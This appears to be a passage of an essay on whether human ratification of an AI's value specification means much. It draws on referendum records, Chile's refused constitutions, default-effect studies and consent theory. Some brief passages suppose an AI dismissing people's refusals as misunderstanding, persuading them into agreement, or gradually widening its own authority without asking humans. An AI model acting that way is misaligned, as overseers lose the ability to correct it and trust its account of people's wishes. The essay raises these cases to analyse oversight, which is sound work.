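National constitutions offer the largest record of people voting on complete texts that others wrote. In *The constitutional referendum in historical perspective*, Elkins and Hudson found that voters approved 168 of 179 new constitutions (94%) but only 277 of 451 amendments (61%). The average yes vote was 84% for new constitutions and 73% for amendments. A complete value specification is more like a new constitution than an amendment, so the 94% figure is more relevant if its causes also apply to AI.

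An average yes vote of 84% does not fit the agenda-setter model well. A setter who knew the voters' limits would push until barely half of them agreed, and the first votes in Oregon did average about 53% yes. Either constitutional drafters leave a wide margin, or voters do not closely compare the text with what happens if they reject it.

Elkins and Hudson suspect that bundling is part of the reason. A constitution may run to 10,000 or 20,000 words on dozens of subjects, while an amendment may be a paragraph on a single subject. Many voters have no real opinion of the whole text, and people without an opinion tend to say yes.

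Bundling can also lead voters who have read every word to approve clauses they would reject separately. Suppose a specification has three clauses and the public consists of three equal groups. Each group gains 5 units from its favourite clause and loses 2 from each of the others. If the clauses are voted on separately, each fails by two to one. Together they leave each group 1 unit better off, so everyone votes for the package. This is a fair compromise, but the drafter could add a fourth clause that leaves every group 0.9 units worse off and still win unanimously. The legal scholar Roberto Gargarella calls such choices "electoral extortion", because people must vote for things they reject to get what they most want.

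Some Pacific island votes fit the bundling explanation. In the Marshall Islands, a package of four amendments passed in 1990, but voters approved only one of 35 separate proposals in 1995. Micronesians approved a whole constitution in 1978 and later accepted four of 26 changes. These comparisons within a country reduce the differences in political system, but the proposals also differed in content. Elkins and Hudson's regressions do not include the length of a text or the number of subjects it covers, so they can't test the explanation directly. (Voting clause by clause is an obvious remedy, with problems of its own.)

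Selection could produce the same record, since governments prefer to hold votes they expect to win. Of the 68 new constitutions that Elkins and Hudson identified in countries whose previous rules required referendums for amendments, only 34 went to a referendum. In five of the 11 failed referendums, the government had been obliged to hold the vote. In another four, leaders such as Uruguay's military regime in 1980 apparently misjudged the public. The remaining two were unusual early cases, including an Australian draft of 1898 that won a majority overall but narrowly missed the required threshold in one colony. If selection explained everything, compulsory votes should fail more often than voluntary ones, but the regressions showed no significant difference. However, the measure of compulsion was crude, and compulsory votes still made up a substantial share of the failures.

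The value of a veto depends partly on how the selection happened. A government that softens its text until polls suggest it will pass is responding to the voters' power to refuse, but one that skips the referendum avoids that power. The 94% figure covers only constitutions that reached a vote, and it doesn't show how much their drafters conceded to win approval.

Part of the gap also arises because new constitutions more often come from governments that don't hold competitive elections, and some official counts are suspect. In established democracies, votes on amendments can be very close. The median yes vote on 44 Swiss amendments was 48.8%, and Australians approved only eight of 44 proposed changes to their constitution. Elkins and Hudson estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in democracy made an amendment 40% less likely to pass. They found no clear effect for new constitutions,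 but so few of these failed that an effect could easily go undetected.

Verdugo's *On the Democratic (but Limited) Virtues of the Chilean Exit Referendum* quotes Elkins and Hudson's estimates that new constitutions were almost 600% more likely to pass than amendments, and still more than 150% more likely after controls for democracy and other factors. (These must be odds, since a 61% chance can't rise sevenfold.) Political systems therefore account for much of the difference, and bundling remains a plausible explanation for some of the rest.

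### Chile's two refusals

Chilean voters have since refused two complete constitutions in free votes. In October 2020, after mass protests, 78% of voters chose to replace the constitution that dated from Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship. An elected Constitutional Convention with a strong left-wing presence wrote a new one. Five days before the vote on it, Hudson (2022) pointed out in *Chile's constitutional referendum* that a rejection would be extremely rare, though polls were predicting one. On 4 September 2022, 61.89% voted against the draft on a turnout of 85.86%. A second elected body, this time with a right-wing majority, wrote another draft, which voters also refused in December 2023.

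Ginsburg and Álvarez (2023), in *It's the procedures, stupid*, blame the Convention's procedures. Its members adopted provisions one at a time by a two-thirds vote and never voted on the whole. Before a final three-week tidying-up, the draft had nearly a hundred incompatibilities, typing errors and grammatical mistakes. They argue that a final vote inside the Convention would have encouraged cooperation and produced a more coherent text. Separate votes may therefore not solve the bundling problem, because clauses affect one another.

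There is evidence that the content of the 2023 draft affected how people voted. *Gambling on the Constitution* (2024) reports a conjoint experiment covering four policy areas. In this type of experiment, researchers vary several features of a proposal at once to see which ones change people's choices. Most voters disliked a clause protecting unborn life, which would probably have restricted abortion, and their opposition to it was decisive despite general support for other provisions. Bundling clauses into a single vote can therefore lead people to reject good clauses as well as accept bad ones.

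Other voters may have been judging something besides the text. In *Rethinking the Role of Issue-Voting in Referenda*, Gonzalez-Ocantos and Melendez combined a conjoint experiment with models of how people voted in a Chilean constitutional referendum. They found that second-order considerations, which are matters other than the proposal itself, such as opinions of the government, played a larger part than earlier research predicted. Refusals on those grounds would block a good text as readily as a flawed one.

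Paredes, Coddou Mc Manus and Suiter (2025), in *Constitutional Change and Referendums in Chile and Ireland*, put more weight on how much each draft tried to change and on the failure of political elites to cooperate. In Ireland, citizens' assemblies discussed specific amendments before several recent referendums, and voters approved same-sex marriage in 2015 and the legalisation of abortion in 2018. Deliberation did not guarantee success, since Irish voters rejected two amendments on family and care in 2024. In Chile's second attempt, an appointed expert commission wrote a draft with cross-party support, but the elected council rewrote it to suit the right.

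The far-right party that dominated the council had little to fear from a refusal, because its worst case was keeping the existing constitution. In the agenda-setter model, a veto pushes a proposer to compromise only if the proposer dislikes the fallback. If an AI already runs on values its drafter prefers, the threat of a refusal gives the drafter little reason to compromise.

Verdugo argues that the 2022 veto moderated the Convention, although not enough. Members rejected radical environmental proposals from one of their own committees and added a reference to future legislation in the clause on abortion. When polls turned against the draft, the governing parties promised to amend it after approval. Verdugo admits that nobody can prove the referendum caused these actions, but a count of refusals would miss any such effect.

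Refusing the first draft was also easier because voters could expect another proposal. Refusal left the old constitution in place, which Verdugo thinks only about 20% of Chileans wanted to keep, but campaigners for rejection promised a new and better one. President Gabriel Boric had also said before the vote that a new process should start at once if the draft failed. The second proposal was again far from the centre, and after voters refused it too, Chile still had the constitution that 78% of voters had chosen to replace.

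*Cases of Failed Amendments Italy and Chile* describes how political leaders in both countries used referendums expecting to win, and lost. In Chile, party campaigns and polling helped voters organise a refusal, and the drafts covered subjects they already had views on, such as pensions and abortion. An AI's specification might attract similar attention if it included a clear position on abortion, but a discount rate for future harms would probably attract much less.

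### A judge whose approval protects nobody

A veto protects people only if the judge who holds it would use it on their behalf. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* questions whether a judge extrapolated from a living person would do so. Its central claim is that giving such a judge an off switch doesn't make it any less urgent to work out what goal an AI should have. It adds that a person can be extrapolated in very many ways, none of them objectively correct.

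In its main example, a team extrapolates a man called Steve and gives the result a veto. Because the team misunderstands what a human mind is, the procedure produces something that is not quite Steve. This being understands everything, including the team's mistake. It is deeply uncomfortable with the AI's goal, but even more uncomfortable with overruling a project that humans started, so it approves. Steve wouldn't have stopped the project either, because he doesn't see what is wrong with it. The AI has no reason to object, since its goal is whatever the flawed definitions produced.

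The post argues that requiring the extrapolated judge to approve of the procedure that created it can make matters worse. The requirement favours a mind like "Dave", who approves of any extrapolation that results in Dave. Dave's approval was certain from the start, so it is no evidence that the procedure represents Steve. The requirement also tends to exclude minds that see a flawed assumption in the procedure, and the AI's goal may depend on the same assumption.

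Even a judge who represented Steve well might not protect Bill, one of billions of people with no special connection to the judge. The judge might stop launches that would fail for technical reasons, and so help the designers achieve a goal that is terrible for Bill. These are thought experiments, and the post doesn't estimate how likely they are. It argues against relying on a judge for safety, not against having one. Ordinary ratifiers avoid the problem of faulty extrapolation because they vote as themselves, but they are no better placed than Steve to refuse a proposal over a flaw they can't see.

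## The view that heavy acceptance can be justified

Ratifiers might be right to approve nearly everything an AI proposes. The AI may know better than they do, or it may have derived the proposal from their own values. They may have had no settled values for the proposal to distort. Or perhaps approval was meant only to give the proposal authority, rather than to test it. Most of the writers who developed these ideas were writing about pensions, gambles or governments, so applying their work to value specifications is an inference.

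### Defaults as recommendations

McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein proposed in *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults* (2006) that people keep defaults partly because they take them as advice. An employer who enrols staff in a pension plan unless they object presumably thinks they ought to save, and an employee who stays enrolled may be following that advice.

*People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options*, a preregistered replication with 602 Americans, supports this reading. People who were more willing to donate their organs were also more likely to think that enrolment should be the default, so a default reveals something about the views of whoever set it. People also inferred policymakers' own preferences from the defaults those policymakers had set. They saw a default of not enrolling as closer to having no default than a default of enrolling was. A specification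 that takes effect unless people object is also a default to act, so ratifiers will probably read it as a definite recommendation. The replicated studies don't show that these inferences cause people to keep a default.

Following a better-informed adviser is rational. Suppose a clause has two possible wordings, equally likely to be the one a ratifier would endorse on full understanding. The ratifier picks the right one 60% of the time and the AI 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. Only the AI is right in 36% of cases (0.9 × 0.4) and only the ratifier in 6% (0.1 × 0.6), so they disagree in 42%. A ratifier who insists on their own view will be wrong in six out of seven disagreements, so the best policy is to approve everything the AI proposes.

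People can be fairly good at judging when to defer. In *Incentives and Information as Driving Forces of Default Effects*, Altmann, Falk and Grunewald (2013) had subjects guess whether a set of nine cards contained more red or more black ones. Subjects received imperfect hints, and so did another player, who set the default answer. When the two players' interests matched, 98% of defaults honestly reflected the setter's hint, and subjects accepted 90% of them. With partly matching interests the figures were 75% and 74%, and with opposed interests 56% and 58%. Someone who ignored the default would still have matched it about half the time, because there were only two answers, so 58% acceptance suggests little deference. Subjects with very good hints of their own almost always abandoned a default that contradicted them. Those with middling hints followed setters with opposed interests somewhat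 too often and lost money as a result.

The economic model behind this experiment assumes that everyone knows the setter's incentives. People ratifying an AI's values would not know them, and may be voting partly to find out whether the AI is on their side. Defaults also influence people through more than the information they carry. In a later paper, *Communicating Through Defaults* (2025), the same three economists found that people were more likely to follow a default than equally informative advice.

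A more basic objection is that the argument is circular if ratification was meant to show that the AI is reliable. If the AI in the example picks the right wording only 50% of the time, the ratifier is right in 60% of disagreements and shouldn't defer. Whether deference is justified therefore depends on the AI's accuracy, which the ratifiers have assumed. An observer who cites their approval as evidence of that accuracy is relying on the same assumption.

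Ratifiers can justify heavy acceptance with evidence of the AI's reliability that doesn't depend on their own approval. For example, researchers could ask the AI to predict what people will conclude after studying a question for a month, then check its predictions. If the predictions are usually accurate, ratifiers have a sound reason to defer to the AI, but their approval adds no evidence for the proposed values beyond the AI's record.

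Deference that is sensible for each person can also waste what the group knows. If 101 ratifiers judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they all defer to an AI that is right 90% of the time, the group will be right only 90% of the time. This comparison applies Condorcet's jury theorem, and Steingrüber and Baum (2025) warn in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* that real voters almost never meet the theorem's conditions of independence and competence. They add that the theorem assumes the question has a correct answer, and it is disputed whether questions about values do.

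### Proposals derived from people's own values

Ratifiers seem to have a stronger reason to accept a proposal if the AI worked it out from what they care about. Refusing it would be like insisting on box A when the diamond you want is in box B. Yudkowsky thought Americans in 1800 would have made this kind of mistake about the year 2000, and he doubted that people today are so different. He suggested that later generations might see some ordinary practices as crimes, such as sending children to school and keeping chimpanzees in cages. Ratifiers could vote down a specification that opposed caging chimpanzees even if it was exactly what they would want on reflection.

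How seriously to take a refusal depends on how far the AI has extrapolated. At short distance, if people still refuse after an explanation, that is a warning. At medium distance, it may only mean that they have more to learn. Yudkowsky imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI and would need years of study before he could say how to program one. At long distance, neither a refusal nor an approval means much.

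A mistaken refusal looks the same as a sound one. People will also reject a proposal from an AI that has misread their values, and the AI could attribute the rejection to their not understanding the proposal yet. More education might settle the matter, but if the AI does the teaching, people may come to agree only because it is persuasive.

Yudkowsky objected to one human reasoning this way about another. If Fred says "I've heard the argument and I still disagree", he thought others should accept that, because people are bad at extrapolating each other's wishes and too fond of interfering for others' good. He did not extend the rule to very powerful machines. He thought giving Fred a genie that warns him about a deadly wish and then grants it anyway was little better than shooting Fred. An AI might be a better judge of Fred than any friend, and less inclined to meddle, but relying on that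 again assumes that the AI is reliable.

His plan does contain a more cautious rule. As our future selves grow more distant from us, the case for doing what they would want should weaken much faster than the case for preventing what they would oppose. If future selves too distant for us to understand will probably value cheesecake, that is a poor reason to fill people's lives with it now, but a good reason to stop anyone destroying what exists. By extension, an AI could ask for some trust when it proposes a prohibition that people don't fully understand, but should expect much less for a sweeping programme they don't understand.

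Several different drafts can also come from the same people's values. In an example from Bell and colleagues, a user types a nonsense sentence to a chatbot, and a human rater prefers the longer of two replies that politely ask what it means. The rater wrote that the shorter reply, which asked the user to rephrase in English, seemed dismissive, but an AI that saw only the choice might infer that people value detail. Principles inferred from ratings also tend to leave out whatever the model already does well, since raters seldom see it go wrong. Bell and colleagues' procedure corrects for both problems. A drafter that used the ratings alone would produce a different text, and it too could truthfully tell ratifiers that the text was based on their own choices.

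### Values that people form while answering

Both sides of that argument assume that people already have values, which a draft may or may not match. Psychologists have found that on unfamiliar questions, people often form a preference only when asked for one.

The classic demonstration, which Lichtenstein and Slovic published in 1971, used pairs of bets. In one pair, the first bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the second gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Each is worth just under $4 on average. Many people said they would rather play the safer bet, but put a higher price on the riskier one when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each. Of 173 subjects, 127 priced the riskier bet higher in every pair in which they had picked the safer one. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers in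 a Las Vegas casino.

Their explanation was that someone naming a price starts from the amount they could win and adjusts too little for the odds, while someone choosing between bets pays more attention to the odds. Neither answer is obviously the real preference. Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler compared such preferences to the pitches in a joke about a baseball umpire, who says they are nothing until he calls them.

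If most people have no view on how much to discount a harm fifty years away, a draft that proposes 0.7 can't pull them away from one. Somebody has to suggest a number, and considering a suggestion is an ordinary way to form an opinion. Heavy acceptance would then be a sign that the draft had helped people make up their minds.

But in that case approval can't test the draft either, because people who take their standard from the draft will find that the draft meets it. Suppose one country ratifies a weight of 0.7 and a similar country, given a different draft, ratifies 0.3. A sea wall that would prevent $100 million of damage in fifty years is worth up to $70 million in the first country and $30 million in the second, so a wall costing $50 million gets built only in the first. Voters in both countries could sincerely say that the specification reflects their values, because they got those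 values from the draft they were given.

The argument is weaker for a clause like the one against deception, since most ratifiers had views about lying long before they read the clause. Even where people have no view, that doesn't mean the AI should supply one. Yudkowsky's rule of leaving options open also covers questions that depend on decisions people have not yet made. An AI following that rule would leave the number in clause 4 blank, or list several numbers with the consequences of each.

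In 1993 Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic discussed surveys that ask people to put a price on environmental damage. They argued that researchers should work less like archaeologists uncovering a value and more like architects helping people build one they can defend. A defender of AI drafting could adopt the same aim and judge a proposal by whether people formed their values under good conditions, with the trade-offs explained and the alternatives in view. A record of how people reached their decision might be evidence of that, but a high approval rate is not.

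### Approval as a source of authority

Consent changes what other people are entitled to do. A surgeon who operates without a patient's signed consent may be committing an assault, even though the signature is poor evidence that the operation is wise. If ratification works the same way, heavy acceptance would mean that most people had authorised the specification, and it would hardly matter that a vote carries only 0.02 bits of information about quality.

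Steingrüber and Baum explain why an AI's values might need authorising. Reasonable people disagree about values, and about whether value questions have correct answers at all, so developers can't justify their choice of values by proving it right. Giving everyone affected a say is meant to provide a political justification in place of the missing theoretical one.

The need for authorisation is greatest where an AI would otherwise force values on people. Steingrüber and Baum give the example of a personal AI assistant that refuses to buy meat. They argue that this isn't coercion if its owner can easily use another assistant or go to the shop, any more than a vegan supermarket coerces its customers, but that it may be if everyone has to shop through that assistant. They conclude that keeping several differently aligned AIs available could prevent coercion without any vote. If an AI with a single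 specification governed much of everyone's life, people would have no alternative. Their authorisation would matter most in that case, but they would also find it hardest to refuse.

Consent theorists generally require that people understand what they are agreeing to, have an acceptable alternative and are free to refuse. In 1748 David Hume mocked the idea that people consent to a government by continuing to live under it. He compared it to saying that a man carried aboard a ship asleep consents to the captain's rule by not leaping into the ocean. The philosopher A. John Simmons later argued that silence can count as consent only if people know they are being asked, have a reasonable period and means to object, and would not face extremely harmful consequences for objecting. An organisation that publishes a specification and counts silence as assent does not meet the first condition for anyone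 who never heard of the specification. If hospitals would stop working after a refusal, even an explicit yes vote looks more like the man's decision to stay on the ship, because voters have no acceptable alternative.

No specification for millions of people could win everyone's consent, so most theories of legitimacy set a different standard. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that theorists should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than for the true ones. Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, develop the idea by criticising two popular proposals, that AI should follow human intentions and that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that both give too little guidance to systems used in many settings by many parties, and that both neglect the need to justify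 an AI's conduct to the people it affects. They favour principles produced by fair processes. Wielinga and Buijsman, in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, likewise prefer grounds for public involvement that don't depend on it leading to better results.

These theories do not obviously support a vote on a finished draft. They require principles to come from a fair process, and when an AI has written every clause, the vote is only the last step of that process. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested a procedure that gives people a larger role. Across five studies, 2,508 participants chose principles for an AI. Some chose behind a "veil of ignorance", John Rawls's device of selecting principles without knowing what position one will occupy. They more often chose principles that put the worst-off first, and more often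 endorsed them on reflection, than people who knew their position. The design of the process therefore affected the content of the principles, whereas people voting on a single text can affect its content only by rejecting it.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) draws a related distinction between the visible forms of law, such as publication and consistent application, and public authorship of its content. A published specification with a 91% yes vote would have the visible forms, but the vote would not establish that the public wrote it in any sense. The paper also calls for accessible challenges, impartial review and effective redress, so that people can have decisions reconsidered. A single vote before the AI is deployed provides none of these.

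Fair processes also have problems. Steingrüber and Baum describe a bootstrapping problem. The rules of any democratic procedure rest on values, such as equal votes, that some of the people affected may reasonably reject. They also worry that the principles everyone can accept will be too minimal to regulate an AI. If someone then fills in the rest, coercion is again a risk. In the invented specification, for example, the public might agree on the two principles and leave the priority order, the weight and the threshold to the drafter.

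Accepting something is also different from having good reason to accept it. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, think it would be hard to justify not using AI's power to distribute benefits and burdens, so long as everyone affected has good reason to accept its decisions. A person's vote can differ from what they have good reason to accept. If authority comes from good reasons, whether those reasons exist matters more than the approval rate, and someone has to check the specification to find out.

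### Contracts that nobody reads

Vast numbers of people accept everyday contracts without knowing what they contain, which makes these contracts a good test of the claim that approval gives authority. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read at most a small part of it.

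In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch describe an experiment in which 543 people signed up to an invented social network called NameDrop. Its terms of service would have taken an average adult 15 to 17 minutes to read. Participants spent an average of 51 seconds on them, and 93% agreed. The terms allowed NameDrop to share users' data with the National Security Agency and with employers, and required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. About 98% of participants missed these clauses. Those who declined the terms had spent about 90 seconds longer on them than those who accepted.

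This comes close to measuring counterfactual acceptance. Since 93% accepted the absurd terms, reasonable terms could have raised acceptance by at most seven percentage points. Nearly all of these people failed consent theory's requirement of understanding, although they were free to refuse and would have lost little by refusing.

A public vote on an AI's values would probably get more attention than a software licence. Newspapers and campaigners would read the text and warn everyone else, as they did in Chile. Economists have proposed a similar mechanism for contracts, in which a minority of careful readers keeps sellers honest for everyone, but Bakos and colleagues found far too few readers for it to work in the software market. Attention to an AI's values may also fade with repeated votes, so that ratifiers who treated the first specification like a constitution treat the tenth routine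 amendment like a software update.

Courts nevertheless enforce many contracts that one party never read. In 1960, the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn justified this by arguing that customers agree specifically to the few terms they negotiate and give "blanket assent" to the rest of the form, provided it contains nothing unreasonable and doesn't undermine the deal they thought they were making. On this account, approving a form without reading it can confer real authority, but only over terms that people could reasonably have expected.

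People who approve a long specification after a glance might authorise its unsurprising clauses in the same way. To keep out surprising clauses, someone independent of the AI would have to read the whole text and have the power to remove them. Llewellyn's test would still be hard to apply to a clause that gives future harms a weight of 0.7, because most people have no idea what number to expect.

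## Do default effects from organ donation and pensions carry over?

The expectation that people will accept whatever an AI proposes draws heavily on research about defaults, most of which comes from company pensions and organ donation. Early studies found very large effects. Later studies found that some of these effects were smaller, mainly by tracking what happened after people accepted a default. None of this research concerned an AI's values, so its relevance depends on how closely each form of ratification resembles the choices studied.

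### The founding studies

Samuelson and Zeckhauser ran their 1988 comparison of neutral and status quo wordings on 486 students, who filled in a questionnaire in class. Two equations summarise the results, where N is the share of students who choose an option in the neutral wording:

share when the option is the status quo = 0.17 + 0.83N

share when another option is the status quo = 0.83N

The gap between the two is 17 percentage points, however popular the option is. Unpopular options gain the most proportionally. If 10% of people choose an option in the neutral wording, about 25% choose it when it is the status quo, while an option that 80% choose rises only to about 83%. The students' answers had no consequences for them, but Samuelson and Zeckhauser also found the bias in Harvard employees' choice of health insurance and in how academics divided their retirement savings between shares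 and bonds.

One of their questions asked for a number. Students played a water commissioner dividing a limited supply between a town and nearby farmers during a drought. Some read that the previous commissioner had given the town 100,000 acre-feet, others 200,000 or 300,000. These groups gave the town an average of 153,000, 183,000 and 200,000 acre-feet, respectively. Raising the previous allocation by 200,000 thus raised the average answer by about 50,000, or a quarter as much. If the same proportion held for clause 4 of the invented specification, raising the existing weight on future harms from 0.3 to 0.7 would raise the average answer by about 0.1.

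Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a change of default at a large American health care and insurance company. Until April 1998, employees had to sign up to join its retirement savings plan. From then on, the company enrolled all new employees unless they declined. It put 3% of their pay into a low-risk fund, though they could change the amount or the investment at any time. Among employees with 3 to 15 months' service, 37% of those hired in the year before the change had joined the plan, compared with 86% of those hired in the year after. The company abolished a one-year waiting period at the same time, but Madrian and Shea found that this made almost no difference to participation.

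The default affected how much people saved as well as whether they saved. Only 4.4% of the earlier recruits contributed 3% of their pay, against 65.1% of the later ones. Many of the later recruits would otherwise have saved nothing, but about 12% would probably have joined anyway and chosen a different rate. Average contributions among members fell from 7.4% of pay to 4.4%, but the average across all recruits, counting non-members as zero, rose from about 2.7% to 3.8%. Madrian and Shea attribute the pattern partly to inertia and partly to employees taking the default as the company's advice.

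The best-known figures come from Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein, who compared 11 European countries in 2003. In four of them, people became organ donors only if they registered, and between 4% and 28% had done so. The other seven presumed consent unless people objected, and between 86% and almost 100% counted as donors. Because countries differ in many other ways, Johnson and Goldstein also ran an online experiment in which 161 people imagined that they had just moved to a new state. The share who ended up as donors was 42% when the state's default was not to donate, 82% when the default was to donate, and 79% when there was no default and people had to choose. Changing the answer took one mouse click, so effort can explain little of the difference.

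Presuming consent produced nearly the same result as asking people to choose without a default, whereas the opt-in default kept many willing donors out. Without the neutral group, an observer would have seen a 40-point gap between the two defaults but couldn't have told which one was out of line with people's wishes. These figures are rough, since each group had only about 54 people.

### Registered consent and actual transplants

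Johnson and Goldstein's estimate of the effect on actual donations was far smaller than the gap in how many people counted as donors. After allowing for differences in transplant facilities, education and religion, they estimated that countries that presumed consent had 16.4 deceased donors per million people, about 16% more than the 14.1 in other countries.

Later researchers compared each country with itself over time, which removes the effect of many differences between countries. Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates*, examined Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales before and after each began to presume consent. The odds of donation were already rising by about 2.7% a year, and changing the default brought no further increase, either immediately or gradually. Only five of the 39 countries that presume consent had suitable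 data, so the result may not hold everywhere.

Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults*, compared six countries that switched to opt-out organ donation with 18 that kept an opt-in system. Switching raised the number of deceased donors by an average of 7%, which could easily be chance, and cut the number of living donors by 29%. The effect on deceased donors ranged from a rise of 5.2 per million people in Argentina to a fall of 3.3 in England, which switched during the Covid-19 pandemic. In the paper's surveys and experiments, people were less willing to donate while alive if they believed the new default had already solved the shortage. A ratified specification might similarly lead people to think an AI's values are settled and to pay less attention to how it behaves.

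Relatives are an important reason why presumed consent often doesn't lead to donation. *Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation* (Jansen, Wind and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of England's population has registered as willing to donate and 4% as unwilling. The law treats most other adults as having consented, but hospital staff still speak to the family. When consent was only presumed, families refused more than half the time. The share of families who agreed to donation, whatever the patient had registered, fell from 69% in 2020 to 57% in 2025. An official evaluation concluded that the new law probably didn't cause this fall, and public opinion of the health service also worsened over the same period.

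The Netherlands switched in the same year but recorded a decision for every adult. By January 2026, 34% had registered a yes, 31% had registered a no, and 11% had left the decision to relatives or another person. The other 24% had not replied and were listed as having no objection. This means 58% of entries permitted donation, compared with 98% or more in most of the opt-out countries in Johnson and Goldstein's data. Counting silence as consent seems to produce near-unanimity mainly where nobody presses people for an answer. Doctors had consent to use the organs of 33.8% of patients who could have donated before the change and 35.8% after it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

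Donation rates also depend on infrastructure. *Qualitative Content and Discourse Analysis Comparing the Current Consent Systems* notes that Spain, whose law resembles England's, had 46.7 donors per million people in 2022, far more than England. The 2019 review *Does changing defaults save lives?* concluded that presumed consent is one factor among many and recommended investment in transplant services.

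Silence also leaves a poor record of what people wanted. *Opt-out defaults do not increase donation rates*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, warns that presumed consent can leave relatives unsure of the dead person's wishes. A specification approved by silence could cause the same problem when an AI first acts on a controversial clause. If officials or courts then have to decide whether the public supports the clause, knowing that few people objected will not help them much.

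### Pension savings after people change jobs

The effect of defaults on pensions also shrinks over time. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied nine American companies that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic annual increases in contributions, or both. They compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after these changes with 55,937 hired in the year before. Using a method similar to that of earlier research, they estimated an average gain in saving of 2.6% of income, but the long-run gain fell to 0.6% when they counted job changes, withdrawals and refusals.

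Much of the difference arose because people who had not been subject to the default raised their own contributions over the following years and partly caught up. Many employees also left before they were entitled to keep all of their employer's contributions, and those who left cashed out 42% of the money in their accounts. Others refused the default annual increases in their contributions. Earlier research had found that about 85% of people accept such increases, but in 21 companies only 43% of employees accepted the first one, 36% the second and 29% the third. The investment company Vanguard reports acceptance of about 60% among its clients' employees, so the lower figures may not be typical. Choi and colleagues suggest that the increases may have been more noticeable at the companies they studied.

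Madrian and Shea's 86% is a sound measure of what people accept when they start a job, but a poor guide to what they will do when they have further chances to decide. People who ratify an AI's specification may get few such chances, since changing jobs doesn't release them from it. A specification could also include an equivalent of automatic contribution increases, such as a clause that lets the AI do slightly more each year without asking a human. Employees can see each contribution increase in their paychecks, and many refuse it, but a gradual change in an AI's authority would probably be harder to notice.

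### How large default effects are on average

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, pooled 58 sets of results from 73,675 people, all comparing an opt-out default with an opt-in one. The two groups differed by an average of 0.68 standard deviations (d = 0.68). In the studies with a yes-or-no choice, making an option the default raised the share of people who chose it by an average of 27 percentage points.

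The effect varied widely. It was clearly positive in 46 of the 58 results and indistinguishable from zero in ten. In the other two, people moved away from the default. Defaults influenced consumer purchases more and environmental choices less, perhaps because people hold environmental preferences more strongly. Jachimowicz and colleagues also had two people rate how each default was likely to work. Defaults had larger effects when they looked like a recommendation or the status quo. The effort of switching made no detectable difference, but few studies varied it much.

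Checks for publication bias, the tendency of journals and researchers to publish striking results, suggested that the average was not inflated. But researchers have fiercely disputed the extent of publication bias in studies of nudges, the wider group of interventions that change how options are presented without removing any or altering incentives. In 2022 a meta-analysis of 447 results put the average effect of nudges at d = 0.43. One group of critics corrected for publication bias and got −0.01. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reported 0.04. These averages combine defaults with very different interventions, such as serving smaller portions in a cafeteria, so they don't estimate the effect of defaults alone.

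A 2026 reanalysis, Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?*, argues that the critics' own models imply large differences in effect between nudges. Of the published results, 91% are positive, which the models explain by assuming that many negative results went unpublished. Averaging only the true effects that the models place above zero gives 0.44 and 0.26. An average of only positive effects is always positive, so these figures don't support the original overall average of 0.43, but they do show that some nudges could have substantial effects even if the overall average is near zero. Defaults are among the likelier candidates.

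*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) avoided the problem of missing results by using the complete records of two teams that test nudges for American governments. In 126 trials involving 23 million people, the average nudge raised the target behaviour by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in journals. Selective publication of small studies could account for the whole gap. The main sample left out default changes, partly because the teams had run only one trial of them, so the 1.4-point average can't be applied to defaults. The result is still a reason to be wary of small published experiments, including Johnson and Goldstein's. Small samples are much less of a problem for studies that use company records covering every employee, as Madrian and Shea's did.

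### Separating preference from default

A large default effect means that many people's choices reveal little about what they want. The choices of everyone else are more informative, and Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show how to isolate them. Let p1 be the share of people who choose an option when it is the default and p0 the share who choose it when it is not. The people who choose it even when it is not the default are p0. Those who reject it even when it is the default are 1 − p1. Together they are the consistent choosers, and the rest are swayed by the default:

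swayed = p1 − p0

share of consistent choosers who want the option = p0 / (1 − p1 + p0)

At the company Madrian and Shea studied, 86% of employees joined the pension plan when joining was the default (p1), and 37% joined when it wasn't (p0). The default therefore swayed 49% of employees. The other 51% would have made the same choice under either default, and about 73% of them (37 of every 51) wanted to join. The same calculation for the 3% contribution rate gives a very different result.

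| Choice | Chosen as default (p1) | Chosen otherwise (p0) | Swayed | Consistent choosers who want it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the plan | 86% | 37% | 49% | 73% |
| Contributing exactly 3% | 65.1% | 4.4% | 60.7% | 11% |
| Joining, lowest-paid employees | 80% | 13% | 67% | 39% |
| Joining, highest-paid employees | 95% | 68% | 27% | 93% |

Most consistent choosers agreed with the company that employees should join the pension plan, but hardly any agreed with it about how much to contribute. The same could easily happen with a value specification. A default might reflect what most people think about a principle such as honesty, while people might accept the number in clause 4 only because it was already there.

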